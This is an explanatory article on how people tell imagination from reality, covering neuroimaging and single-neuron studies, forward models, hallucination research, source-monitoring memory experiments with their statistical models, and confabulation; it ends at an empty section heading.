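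Dijkstra and her colleagues looked for the combined signal in a 2025 brain-imaging study in *Neuron*. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails* reports that 26 people looked for a faint pattern, which was present on half the trials, while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. The strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, an area that helps to process what we see, predicted whether people would call the pattern real, regardless of whether it was. When people imagined very vividly, this activity could be as strong as if they had seen something, and those were the trials on which they made mistakes. Activity in the anterior insula rose along with it when people answered "real". The researchers think that the anterior insula turns the graded signal into a yes or a no.

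Brain scans can show only that brain activity correlates with people's judgements. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, Dijkstra plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus directly to find out whether that makes things seem more or less real, though she calls this technically very difficult. A second experiment concerns context. Dijkstra points out that someone who imagines a pink elephant extremely vividly still won't believe it is real, because pink elephants don't exist.

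Strength can't be the only cue to whether something is seen or imagined. Some people have hyperphantasia, imagery so vivid that it should regularly cross a threshold for seeming real, yet they experience it as imagined. A shape seen at dusk can be fainter than a good mental image and still obviously be real. A threshold could still play a role if each person had their own, but then strength alone would not determine whether an experience seems real.

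Recordings from single neurons complicate the matter further, because seeing and imagining an object can activate the same cells. In April 2026, Varun Wadia and colleagues published a study in *Science* of epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes also recorded individual cells in the ventral temporal cortex, the region that contains the fusiform gyrus. The researchers first worked out which visual features each cell responded to. Then the patients closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects they had seen. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports that about 40% of the cells reactivated, responding much as they had during seeing, and that the team could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity.

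This is better evidence for a shared system than brain imaging can give, because the same cells responded during both seeing and imagining. Brain imaging can't rule out that imagination has its own neurons right next to those for perception. But Wadia told Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that the cells reactivated "with roughly equal strength". If so, a threshold on a single cell's activity could do little to separate seeing from imagining. The total activity across cells might still differ, since only 43 of the 107 cells in this part of the study reactivated, although some others responded only during imagery.

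*A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) highlights another result from the same study, that a computer program could tell from a small number of these neurons whether the patient was seeing an object or imagining it. The region therefore contains this information, but it is unclear which difference the program detected, and nobody knows whether the rest of the brain uses it.

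The brain may tell imagining from seeing by the pattern of activity rather than its strength. *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain* (2025) found that activity in early visual cortex varies in only about half as many independent ways during imagery as during seeing, and that these ways are partly different. A brain that could detect this difference could recognize imagery even when it was vivid. The difference might be easiest to find early in the visual system, since Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) reports that imagery and perception overlap most in later stages, where the brain has already turned sensation into meaning. The mixing model remains a reasonable account of what people report about faint stripes, but it is probably too simple to explain how the brain could tell an imagined birthday party from a real one.

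### Subtracting what one expects

The brain can check a prediction, unlike a mental image of a tomato, against the input that follows. It needs to do this constantly because people cause much of their own sensory input. When someone moves their eyes, for example, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, yet the room appears to stand still.

The standard explanation involves an efference copy, which is a copy of a command to the muscles, and a comparator, which checks the incoming signal against a prediction. For an eye movement it works like this:

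1. The brain commands the eye muscles to turn the eyes 10 degrees to the right. It sends a copy of the command to a forward model, which has learned what such commands do.
2. The forward model predicts that the scene will shift 10 degrees to the left relative to the eye.
3. The eyes turn and the actual input arrives. Suppose that one object shifts by 12 degrees.
4. The comparator subtracts the predicted shift from the actual one. The remaining 2 degrees are movement that the command doesn't account for, so the person sees the object move.

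A forward model is a world model for one's own body. When someone gently presses the side of an open eye through the lid, the eye moves without a command from the brain to the eye muscles. Without that command, the forward model makes no prediction for the brain to subtract, and the room seems to jump.

The best-known evidence comes from touch. Most people can't tickle themselves, and in the late 1990s Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith used a pair of robot arms to investigate why. Participants moved one arm with their left hand, and the other arm reproduced the movement by stroking their right palm with a piece of foam. When the stroke came without delay, it tickled less than the same stroke from the experimenters. The tickle became stronger as the researchers increased the delay between movement and stroke from zero to 200 milliseconds, and also when they rotated the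 direction of the stroke relative to that of the hand.

The delay matters because moving might simply make people less sensitive to touch, which would also explain the basic result. The participants made the same movements with and without the delay, so a general loss of sensitivity would have made both strokes feel weaker by the same amount. The delay changed how well the touch matched what they had reason to expect from their own movement.

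This mechanism subtracts from the sensory signal, whereas Dijkstra and Fleming's results indicate that imagery adds to it. They suggest that both can be right. The touch of one's own hand is as strong as the touch of someone else's, so the brain couldn't separate them with a threshold on signal strength and needs another method. Visual imagery is usually too weak to cause confusion, so the brain gains nothing by suppressing it. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact to reconcile the results, and they say it needs testing.

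### Two explanations for hallucinated voices

Many people with schizophrenia hear voices. Frith and others have attributed this to a failure of the comparator. On this account, inner speech is a kind of action, so it normally comes with a prediction of what the inner voice will be like. If the prediction is missing or wrong, the comparator can't cancel out the inner voice, and the words seem to come from someone else.

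Blakemore, Frith and colleagues tested the idea with touch in 2000. Patients who heard voices, or who felt that an outside force controlled their movements, rated their own touch just as intense and ticklish as the experimenter's. Patients without these symptoms rated their own touch weaker, as healthy people do. A faulty comparator would produce this result, although the study tested touch rather than voices.

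Research on inner speech gives less decisive support. Scientific American describes a 2016 study in which healthy people listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words. Those more prone to hallucinations reported a voice more often, whether or not there was one. A weak subtraction would explain this, but so would the mixing model if these people's inner speech were louder or their threshold lower.

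The comparator account also predicts too many hallucinations. Tunes and images that come to mind unbidden have no intention behind them to supply a prediction, yet people rarely take them for real, so a missing prediction can't be enough to make something seem external. A missing prediction also doesn't explain why a hallucinated voice seems to belong to somebody, often a particular person with opinions about the listener.

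The rival explanation is that the prediction is too strong. In many theories of perception, what a person perceives is a compromise between what they expect and what reaches their senses:

$$\text{percept} = w \times \text{expectation} + (1 - w) \times \text{input}$$

The weight $w$ should be high when the input is noisy and the expectation has proved reliable. Suppose someone expects a tone of strength 3 but there is silence, an input of 0. With a weight of 0.2, the percept has a strength of 0.6, below the threshold of 2 from the earlier example. With a weight of 0.8, it reaches 2.4, and the person hears a tone. Most people have experienced a mild version of this when they were eagerly waiting for a visitor and heard a knock, though nobody had knocked.

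Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett tested this explanation in a 2017 experiment that deliberately produced such hallucinations. They repeatedly paired a checkerboard pattern with a tone until people who saw the pattern expected the tone. On later trials the tone was often barely audible or absent. Hearing the tone when it is absent is a conditioned hallucination. The researchers compared four groups: people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, people with such an illness who didn't, people who regularly heard voices but had no such illness (some described themselves as psychics), and people with neither.

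Both groups of voice-hearers reported hearing absent tones more often than the groups that didn't hear voices, and were more confident that they had heard them. A mathematical model fitted to the answers indicated that voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations. The choice of groups makes this convincing. Psychotic illness and its treatment could affect performance in many ways, but the voice-hearing psychics weren't ill, and the comparison groups included ill patients who didn't hear voices.

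Later work has mostly supported the link. Eren Kafadar and colleagues reported in 2022 that conditioned hallucinations, and the extra weight on expectations, vary with how prone a person currently is to hallucinating, so they don't seem to be a fixed trait. Katharina Schmack and colleagues (2021) found something similar in mice. The mice indicated whether they had heard a tone and then waited for a reward, and a long wait presumably meant they were confident. They more often confidently reported absent tones when the researchers made tones more frequent or raised dopamine in part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Dopamine is of interest because antipsychotic drugs block it.

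There is also contrary evidence. Most people who look at the inside of a hollow mask see a normal face that sticks out, because they strongly expect faces to stick out. People with schizophrenia are more likely to see that the mask is hollow, which suggests that in this case their expectations are too weak.

The two accounts of voices may be about different predictions, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though one attributes voices to a prediction that is too weak and the other to a prediction that is too strong. The comparator uses a forecast of what one's own action will cause, and subtracts it. The checkerboard creates a forecast of what the world will do, which the brain adds to the evidence. A person could have a weak forecast of the first kind and give too much weight to the second. Their brain would then predict their inner speech poorly, and they would readily hear it as the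 voice they were expecting. No experiment described here measured both forecasts in the same people, which would be the obvious next step.

It is also hard to tell what an expectation does. It could add to the signal, so that the person really hears something, or it could lower the threshold, so that they say "yes" to a weaker signal. In the example with the stripes, adding 1 to the signal and lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 give the same answers. Confidence ratings help a little, because someone who is only guessing "yes" should feel unsure, and the voice-hearers didn't feel unsure.

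### Could the brain learn the difference?

None of this explains where the threshold comes from. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) proposes that the brain learns to distinguish real activity from activity it has generated, in the same way as a type of artificial neural network. In such a network, a generator imitates real data, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator receives both real and generated examples and estimates which are real. Training makes the discriminator better at spotting imitations and the generator better at producing imitations that the discriminator mistakes for real data, so each makes the other's task harder.

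In Gershman's version, the visual system is the generator and an area at the front of the brain is the discriminator. A person experiences something as real when the discriminator accepts it. This would explain why people in a wallpapered room seem to see the pattern clearly at the edges of their vision, where the eye picks up little detail, but not behind their heads, even though they are just as certain that it continues there. According to Gershman, the brain's simulation of the edges is good enough to pass as real, but its simulation of what lies behind the head isn't.

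The mathematics of the best possible discriminator is simple. Let $r(s)$ be how often real input produces a signal $s$, and $g(s)$ how often the generator does. If both sources are equally common, the probability that a signal is real is

$$D(s) = \frac{r(s)}{r(s) + g(s)}.$$

This contains the threshold model as a special case. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that real signals have an average strength of 3 and imagined ones an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then the formula becomes

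$$D(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(s-2)}},$$

which passes one half at exactly $s = 2$. A brain that had learned the two distributions would therefore behave as if it had a threshold of 2, without anyone having set it.

The same reasoning may explain Perky's result. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that her participants had a high threshold because in 1910 a hidden projector was the last thing anyone would suspect. If real signals are nine times rarer than imagined ones in some situation, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to about 3.1. Faint stripes plus matching imagery, which had an even chance of seeming real, would then pass only 14% of the time. The signals still add up, and yet the person nearly always puts the picture down to imagination. (Dijkstra and Fleming also mention that Perky's sample was small and that her result could have been a fluke.)

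The formula also implies a problem with the proposal. If the generator became perfect, $r$ and $g$ would be equal for every signal, so $D$ would be one half everywhere and the discriminator could only guess. Training pushes the generator towards this point, so a brain that learned this way would tend to lose its ability to tell imagination from reality. Healthy adults are nowhere near that point. Either the generator stays far from perfect, perhaps because of the downward wiring that makes imagery weak, or the discriminator has cues that the generator can't reproduce, such as context or the effort of calling up an image.

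Gershman describes his discussion as "rampantly speculative", and leaves open how neurons could carry out the training. Much of the evidence he cites, such as activity at the front of the brain when people judge whether they saw or imagined something, would also fit a built-in discriminator that never learned anything, or a brain that simply judges by vividness. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, are trying to distinguish that last possibility from a dedicated signal for what is real. They searched existing scans for regions where activity differs between perceiving and imagining regardless of content, and found candidates in the frontal, parietal and occipital parts of the brain. The next step is to find out whether activity in any of these regions still differs when what people imagine is as vivid as what they perceive. If it does, that would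 favour a discriminator that uses more than vividness.

Even this wouldn't show that the brain learns the distinction. To test that, people could spend weeks with a display that mixed faint real patterns into their imagery, and receive feedback on which was which. A learned discriminator should adjust to the changed statistics, and people should get better at telling the two apart on individual trials. Participants in the confidence study couldn't do this, even though many of them knew about the bias.

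The proposal's boldest claim is that the discriminator also trains the generator. If so, a person whose discriminator was damaged would start to confuse mental images with perceptions at once, and over the following months their images should also become less lifelike, because nothing would be correcting them. If their imagery stayed as good as before, the brain might still have a discriminator, but imagination would have to learn from something else.

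## How do people tell the memory of an event from the memory of a thought?

While the stripes are on the screen, a person who isn't sure they are real can look again. The next day, the person has only a memory of stripes, which may come from the screen or from imagination. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it.

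In 1981, Johnson and Raye proposed that people infer whether a memory came from an event or a thought. Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the idea to sources of every kind in 1993, in what is now called the source-monitoring framework. Its central claim is that memories have no labels giving their source, so people have to work it out from what a memory contains. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the features that help: sensory details such as colour or pitch, the place and time, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental work such as reasoning or searching for a word. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio.

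On average, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of thoughts contain more traces of mental work. To judge where a memory came from, people may weigh these features against each other or compare the memory with similar earlier ones. They usually do this quickly and without noticing, but they can also reason about it. For example, they might trust their memory of a journey more after finding the train ticket, or less if a companion remembers the day differently.

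Reasoning can overrule a vivid memory. The magazine Nautilus describes a study that surveyed participants after a debriefing. Only 8% still believed that the event in their false memory had happened, though the memory was presumably as vivid as before.

People also recognise something they have met before sooner than they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it. Johnson and colleagues found this in 1994 by having people answer at a signal, which came at different times after a word appeared.

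### The word-pair task

To study source judgements, psychologists need content that is the same whichever source it came from, so that knowing the content doesn't reveal its source. Garrison and colleagues used 288 familiar pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "bacon and eggs". Their 45 participants saw or heard some pairs complete, and supplied the missing second word of the others themselves. After every 24 pairs, they received the first words again, mixed with 12 new ones, and said for each whether they had perceived its partner, they had imagined it, or the pair was new.

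People remembered the pairs they had completed themselves better than those they had read or heard (89.8% against 82.8%, after subtracting the rate at which they falsely recognised new pairs). They also showed an externalising bias, mistaking imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

Garrison and colleagues probably overestimated this bias, however, because they divided wrong-source answers by all errors, including cases where people had forgotten the pair. Suppose people give the wrong source for 10 words out of 100 of each kind, but forget 8 imagined words and 15 perceived ones. Wrong-source answers then make up 10 of 18 errors for imagined words and 10 of 25 for perceived ones, which looks like a bias even though people confused the sources equally often.

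*Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by using another version of the task. Either the participant or the experimenter read each pair aloud, and the accuracy figures count only pairs that participants recognised. Participants correctly attributed 96% of the experimenter's pairs to the experimenter, but only 88% to 90% of their own pairs to themselves. They therefore credited their own pairs to the experimenter about three times as often as they credited the experimenter's pairs to themselves.

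Johnson and Raye called one explanation the "it had to be you" effect. People believe that they would remember coming up with a word, so when they find no trace of doing so, they conclude that it came from someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the words people make up leave a trace of effort that they can find later, that words they read never do, and that both kinds are equally common. A word without a trace is then 2.5 times as likely to have been read as made up. Even an ideal reasoner would answer "read" for every word without a trace, and would err only by mistaking made-up words for read ones. Someone who believes that 95% of made-up words leave a trace would make the same errors but put the odds at 20 to 1, and so be far too confident.

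If this explanation is right, people should attribute their vaguest memories to the outside world. Experiments that measure how precisely people remember an experience have found that they are more likely to attribute a self-generated experience to an external source when their memory of it is less precise.

People can learn to judge more accurately whether a memory came from an event or a thought. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024) compared feedback about accuracy with feedback about speed. The accuracy feedback improved people's source judgements for imagined items and made their confidence a better guide to the accuracy of those judgements. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), which gave a similar task to language models, notes that how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy depends on the source of the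 memory.

### Changing the cues

If people infer a memory's source from its features, changing those features should change their errors. Garrison and colleagues varied whether participants saw or heard the pairs, and whether they then said each pair aloud or in their heads.

After hearing the pairs, participants were about 1.1 standard deviations worse at identifying which words they had imagined than after seeing the pairs. They did equally well on perceived words either way. This is probably because a word spoken silently in one's head resembles a heard word more than a printed one. Weak memories can't explain the result, because people recognised these imagined pairs at least as well as the ones they had heard. An earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues made the resemblance closer by having some people imagine words in another speaker's voice. They were more likely to claim later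 that they had heard that speaker say the words than people who had imagined them in their own voice.

Saying the pairs aloud improved source judgements. This is surprising because participants said the perceived pairs aloud too, so they couldn't tell where a word came from just by remembering that they had said it. Garrison and colleagues suggest that planning to say a word one has just thought of takes more mental work than repeating a word one has just read, and that the extra work leaves a memory trace that helps identify the source. They didn't measure planning, so this is a guess. Neither change affected the externalising bias.

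Experiments that vary how hard it is to produce a word or an image give more direct evidence for the role of mental work. The more work people had to do, the better they later recognized the word or image as their own. Words related to those people are studying come to mind with almost no work, so they are easy to mistake for words on the list. In a well-known procedure, people study a list such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. According to the framework, "sleep" came to mind while they studied the list and left little trace of having come from their own minds.

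Features can also come from a different memory. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, had people see some objects and imagine others. People more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it looked like one they had seen, or was related to it in meaning. Errors increased with the number of seen objects that the imagined one resembled. So someone can correctly remember seeing a round object but be wrong about which one it was.

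### Imagination inflation

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect called imagination inflation. In 1996, Maryanne Garry, Charles Manning, Elizabeth Loftus and Steven Sherman asked people how sure they were that various events had happened to them in childhood, such as breaking a window with their hand. The participants then imagined some of these events. Afterward, they were more confident that events they had first thought unlikely had happened, and the increase was larger for those they had imagined.

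In a 1998 study, Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger had participants perform some small actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and later imagine others. Participants were more likely to claim that they had performed an action if they had imagined it. Because the researchers knew which actions each person had performed, they could rule out the possibility that imagining an event, like the broken window, only reminded some people of a real one.

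Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that very low ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to rise on a second measurement whatever happens in between. Garry and colleagues agreed that their data contained such a rise, but replied that it should affect imagined and unimagined events equally, and so can't explain why confidence in the imagined events rose more.

Psychologists still disagree about why imagining an event can make people believe it happened. People may treat sensory detail as a sign that an event was real, which would account for why they form more false memories when they imagine an action in sensory detail. But explaining how an event could have happened, or just paraphrasing a description of it, also makes people more confident that it did, and neither requires a vivid image. In those cases, people may take the event's familiarity as a sign that it happened.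 The two explanations could both be right, since repeatedly imagining an event makes it both more detailed and more familiar.

Absurd thoughts are easier to mistake for memories of real events than the pink elephant example suggests. Some people who had imagined kissing a vending machine later believed that they had done it. The same effect may lead innocent suspects to confess when police repeatedly ask them to imagine committing the crime.

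### What brain imaging adds

Psychologists often attribute reality monitoring to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain where the two hemispheres meet. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues tested this in *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (2023) by combining nine studies with 172 healthy people in total. Each study compared people's brain activity when they judged the source of self-generated items with their activity when they judged the source of external ones.

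At a lenient statistical threshold, the right medial prefrontal cortex and part of the cerebellum were more active for self-generated items. However, researchers test thousands of locations in a brain scan, so some will pass such a threshold by chance. After Lavallé and colleagues corrected for this, the only remaining difference was a decrease in activity around the connections of the right anterior thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that nobody had expected to be central.

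The result for the prefrontal cortex may be weak because nine studies are too few to detect a real effect. Another possible explanation is that the area's reputation comes partly from the many studies that examined no other area. Lavallé and colleagues excluded those studies because a search confined to one area can't find anything elsewhere.

Brain stimulation gives better evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex matters. In *Establishing a Causal Role for Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Reality Monitoring*, people completed sentences such as "The stove provided the ___" or read complete ones, and later judged which final words were their own. They did this after real magnetic stimulation of the area and after sham stimulation. According to Lavallé and colleagues, stimulating the area can improve performance. Damage to the front of the brain can also leave patients acting on memories of things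 that never happened.

The part of the cerebellum in this result was also active in a separate set of studies, in which people judged whether a movement or a voice was their own. Researchers think the cerebellum predicts the effects of one's own actions. If such a prediction left a trace in memory, it could later help people recognise their own words. But this overlap also appeared only at the lenient threshold.

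### People prone to hallucinations

Patients who hallucinate attribute their own words to an external source more often than other patients or healthy people do. Many psychologists believe that hallucinations lie on a continuum, from occasional odd experiences to psychosis. If so, and if such errors cause hallucinations, healthy people who sometimes hear things that aren't there should show a milder form of the same problem.

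The 2017 experiment with pairs read aloud tested this prediction. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues gave 677 people a questionnaire and selected 25 with high scores for hearing things that weren't there and 22 with low scores. The high scorers distinguished perceived from imagined words 84% of the time and the low scorers 85%. They distinguished their own speech from the experimenter's 93% and 92% of the time, respectively. Both groups showed an externalising bias, and it wasn't reliably larger among the high scorers. In a second experiment with 124 people, proneness to hallucinations was also unrelated to how well they remembered whether they had said a word aloud or silently.

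These groups were small, and an earlier study of undergraduates had found the predicted bias. But a much larger study, *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021), tested 1,394 people at 11 sites and online, and again found no link between hallucinatory experiences and source memory. People with more hallucinatory experiences did more often report sounds that weren't there in a listening task. This suggests that a low threshold for hearing something and a poor memory for where words came from are separate problems.

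*Intentional inhibition but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness* (2019) proposes that source memory may distinguish people who hear voices and cope well from those who need psychiatric help. That would explain why patients have trouble with source memory and healthy volunteers don't. Alternatively, the questionnaires used to measure hallucination-proneness may mostly detect brief, mild experiences that have little in common with patients' voices.

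In either case, the evidence doesn't fit the idea that some people have one weak faculty that causes every kind of error. False-memory experiments also count against this idea. When a large group of people took three different false-memory tests, including one on imagination inflation, those who did badly on one were hardly more likely to do badly on the others.

### Separating memory from guessing

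Whether people in these experiments remember a source or guess it is impossible to tell from a single answer. Someone who has forgotten where a word came from but always guesses "external" will be right about every external word. William Batchelder and David Riefer proposed a way to separate the two in 1990, and Ute Bayen and colleagues developed it further in 1996. Their multinomial processing-tree model treats an answer as the end of a path with several branches, each of which has a probability:

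1. The person recognises the word with probability $D$.
2. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability $d$ and answer correctly.
3. If they recognise the word but don't remember its source, they guess "external" with probability $a$ and "imagined" otherwise.
4. If they don't recognise the word, they guess that it is old with probability $b$. They then guess "external" with probability $g$. If they don't guess that it is old, they answer "new".

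To find the probability of an answer, one multiplies along each path that leads to it and adds up the paths. Suppose $D = 0.8$, $d = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, and the person leans towards "external" whenever they guess, with $a = g = 0.7$. For an observed word, the probability of the correct answer is

$$Dd + D(1-d)a + (1-D)bg = 0.4 + 0.28 + 0.042 = 0.722.$$

For an imagined word, it is

$$Dd + D(1-d)(1-a) + (1-D)b(1-g) = 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.018 = 0.538.$$

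This person remembers both sources equally well, but gives the right source for 72% of observed words and only 54% of imagined ones. The whole difference comes from guessing. Leaving out the words they call "new" doesn't remove this difference, because the figures are then 84% and 63%.

Researchers have to work in the opposite direction, from the answers to the probabilities. New words make this possible. If the person also knows that a new word is new with probability 0.8, and otherwise guesses as before, their answers look like this:

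| | "External" | "Imagined" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed words** | 72.2% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| **Imagined words** | 32.2% | 53.8% | 14.0% |
| **New words** | 4.2% | 1.8% | 94.0% |

Nobody can remember the source of a word they never studied, so the bottom row shows pure guessing. The person calls 6% of new words old, and 70% of those "external", which gives $g = 0.7$. They call 86% of the studied words old, 80 percentage points more than the new words, so $D = 0.8$. The 6% must come from the 20% of new words they don't identify as new, so $b = 0.3$. If $a$ equals $g$, the remaining answers give $d = 0.5$ for both sources.

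That last step assumes that people guess the same way about words they recognise and words they don't, which may not be true. If this person guessed evenly between the two sources for recognised words ($a = 0.5$), the same table would imply that they remember the source of 70% of the observed words they recognise, but only 30% of the imagined ones. So we can't tell from the table alone whether the externalising bias comes from guessing or from poorer memory for one's own thoughts.

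Studies of patients often use a simpler score. *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations* (2021), for example, calculates the share of recognised words that were given the correct source, separately for imagined and heard words, and averages the two. Averaging cancels a bias towards answering "external" as long as memory for both sources is equal. But the score still depends on recognition. For the person in the example it is 73%, and if $D$ fell from 0.8 to 0.5 it would drop to 69% with no change in source memory. A group could therefore seem worse at judging sources just because it recognised fewer words. This probably doesn't account for the schizophrenia results, since Garrison, Bond and colleagues report that patients tend to do worse at judging sources even when they recognise words normally.

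People can be more accurate at naming the source of items whose source they remember less well. Schaper, Bayen and Hey (2022), in *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring*, showed people the names of objects in either a kitchen or a bathroom. Half of the objects were in the expected room, such as a frying pan in the kitchen, and half weren't. In one group of 72 people, participants later named the correct room for 71% of the expected objects and 64% of the unexpected ones, but the model's estimate of source memory was 0.48 for expected objects and 0.83 for unexpected ones. When participants didn't remember the room, they guessed the expected one three times out of four, which raised their score for expected objects. The estimate of 0.48 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.79, but earlier experiments had found the same pattern.

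These participants also misjudged their own memory. Right after studying each object, they rated how likely they were to remember its room, and they gave higher ratings to expected objects (a difference of 1.4 standard deviations). A second group made their ratings after a delay, once they had tried to recall the room. Their ratings did not differ reliably between expected and unexpected objects, but were higher when they had just recalled the room correctly than when they had got it wrong. Trying to remember a source thus gave people some idea of how well they knew it.

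### A dispute over the tree

The model's tree also puts recognition before source memory. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, compared this tree with one that starts with source memory. In their alternative, a person either recalls the whole episode, including the source, or doesn't but may still find the item familiar. This fits theories in which the hippocampus supports full recollection and a neighbouring area supports familiarity.

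The participants were 18 younger adults, 18 older adults and 3 people with damage to the hippocampus, who had to remember on which side of a scene an object had appeared. Under standard scoring, older adults were worse than younger adults at both recognising objects and remembering their positions, but under both tree models only the difference for position was reliable. For the patients, standard scoring showed no reliable impairment, while both tree models showed impairments in recognition and source memory. Three patients are too few to settle what the hippocampus does, but the comparison shows that the conclusions depended heavily on the scoring method.

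In a second experiment that also used confidence ratings, the source-first tree fitted the answers better, which Cooper and colleagues took as support for it. David Kellen and Henrik Singmann objected that the fits differed because some of the probabilities changed meaning between branches of the same tree. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) accepted this in their reply, *Assumptions behind scoring source and item memory impact on conclusions about memory*, and no longer claimed that the better fit favoured the source-first tree. They maintained that the choice of tree still matters when both fit equally well.

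Their example supposes that hippocampal damage lowers the chance of recalling the whole episode from 0.6 to 0.4. When recall fails, healthy people and patients alike still recognise the item with probability 0.8. In the source-first tree, item memory is 0.8 in both groups, so the damage affects only source memory. The standard tree counts every recognised item, with or without its source, which gives

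$$1 - (1-0.6)(1-0.8) = 0.92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - (1-0.4)(1-0.8) = 0.88.$$

A researcher using the standard tree would therefore report that the damage also impairs item memory. Both analyses fit the answers equally well, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the task about how memory works.

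## What does confabulation show about how the check fails?

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two women who acted on false beliefs about their work. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm burst in her brain, was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with an inflammation of the brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both women were surrounded by evidence that they were not at work, but it didn't change what they believed or did.

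Both were confabulating, and Schnider separates four forms of the condition:

- **Intrusions** are items that someone adds when recalling a list or a story in a memory test.
- **Momentary confabulations** are false statements in conversation or in answer to a question. Clinicians report this form most often.
- **Fantastic confabulations** defy plausibility, and occur in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis.
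- **Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations** are false ideas on which patients act, as the psychiatrist did. These patients also have amnesia and are wrong about the date, where they are and why they are there.

A patient can have one form of confabulation without another. Intrusions occur independently of the other forms, and only a fairly small share of patients who make false statements in conversation also confuse the past with the present. Other researchers classify confabulation differently. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* reports that Michael Kopelman's terms, provoked and spontaneous confabulation, are the most common today, and *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that there is no consensus on causes, classification or even a definition. This lack of consensus accounts for some of the disagreement between theories, which were developed to explain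 different patients.

### A test of what belongs to the present

Schnider and his colleagues developed a test that separates patients like the psychiatrist from other people with amnesia. It works like this:

1. The person sees a long series of pictures, one at a time, and some pictures come up again. For each one, the person says whether it has already appeared in the series.
2. After a break, the same pictures return in a different order, again with repeats. The person answers the same question, but counts only appearances in the current run.

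| | First appearance in this run | Repeat in this run |
|---|---|---|
| **First run** | Unfamiliar; correct answer "no" | Familiar; correct answer "yes" |
| **Second run** | Familiar; correct answer "no" | Familiar; correct answer "yes" |

In the first run, a person can answer correctly by saying "yes" to whatever looks familiar. In the second run everything looks familiar, so the person has to sense whether the familiarity comes from this run or the first.

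Healthy people find this easy. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016) reports that 19 healthy adults were right about 96% to 97% of first appearances in the second run, only slightly fewer than in the first. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate may do badly, but about equally badly in both runs. Patients who act on their confabulations get sharply worse in the second run. They increasingly say "yes" to pictures that have not yet appeared in it, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes between runs, compared with one minute for healthy people.

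The more these false alarms increased, the more questions patients got wrong about the date, the place and their situation. When individual patients recovered on the test, they also stopped confabulating. These links make it unlikely that the test measures something incidental.

The test can miss confusion in some patients. A patient with amnesia so severe that he remembers nothing from the first run can't confuse it with the second, so he may pass. Another patient was so wary of the second run that he denied that any picture was a repeat, and his confusion showed only when the researchers told him that they would count correct recognitions too. Schnider also concedes that the test may predict confusion poorly among patients with the same diagnosis but different severities of amnesia. His own studies compared patients with similarly severe amnesia.

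### Sorting a memory before recognising it

Schnider says that among patients with a localized brain injury, everyone who acted on confabulations had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to areas directly connected with it. This cortex lies on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. The lesions of 14 such patients overlapped most there, and the same region, known as area 13, became active when healthy people repeated the test.

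*Get real* (Liverani, Freitas and colleagues, 2020), a later scanning study of 22 children aged 10 to 13, found more orbitofrontal activity in the second run than in the first. But the region was also more active for first appearances than for repeats, by about the same amount in both runs. If it only filtered out old memories, the extra activity should have been concentrated in first appearances in the second run, the only condition in which familiarity is misleading.

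Scalp electrodes recorded a negative signal at the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after every kind of picture except those appearing for the first time in the second run. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures began to differ only at around 400 to 600 milliseconds, which Schnider takes to be when recognition happens. He concludes that the brain sorts a memory as relevant or irrelevant to the present before the person recognises what it is a memory of, a process he calls orbitofrontal reality filtering.

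Schnider suggests that the filter also affects what people remember later. On his account, a thought is already marked as real or as fantasy when it enters memory, and if the filter fails, the thought is stored in the same form as an event. Confabulating patients sometimes recall things they have only talked about as if they had lived through them. Schnider's account contradicts the source-monitoring framework, which holds that memories carry no such labels, but the observation fits both, because a patient who infers sources badly could make the same mistake.

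### The right source and the wrong time

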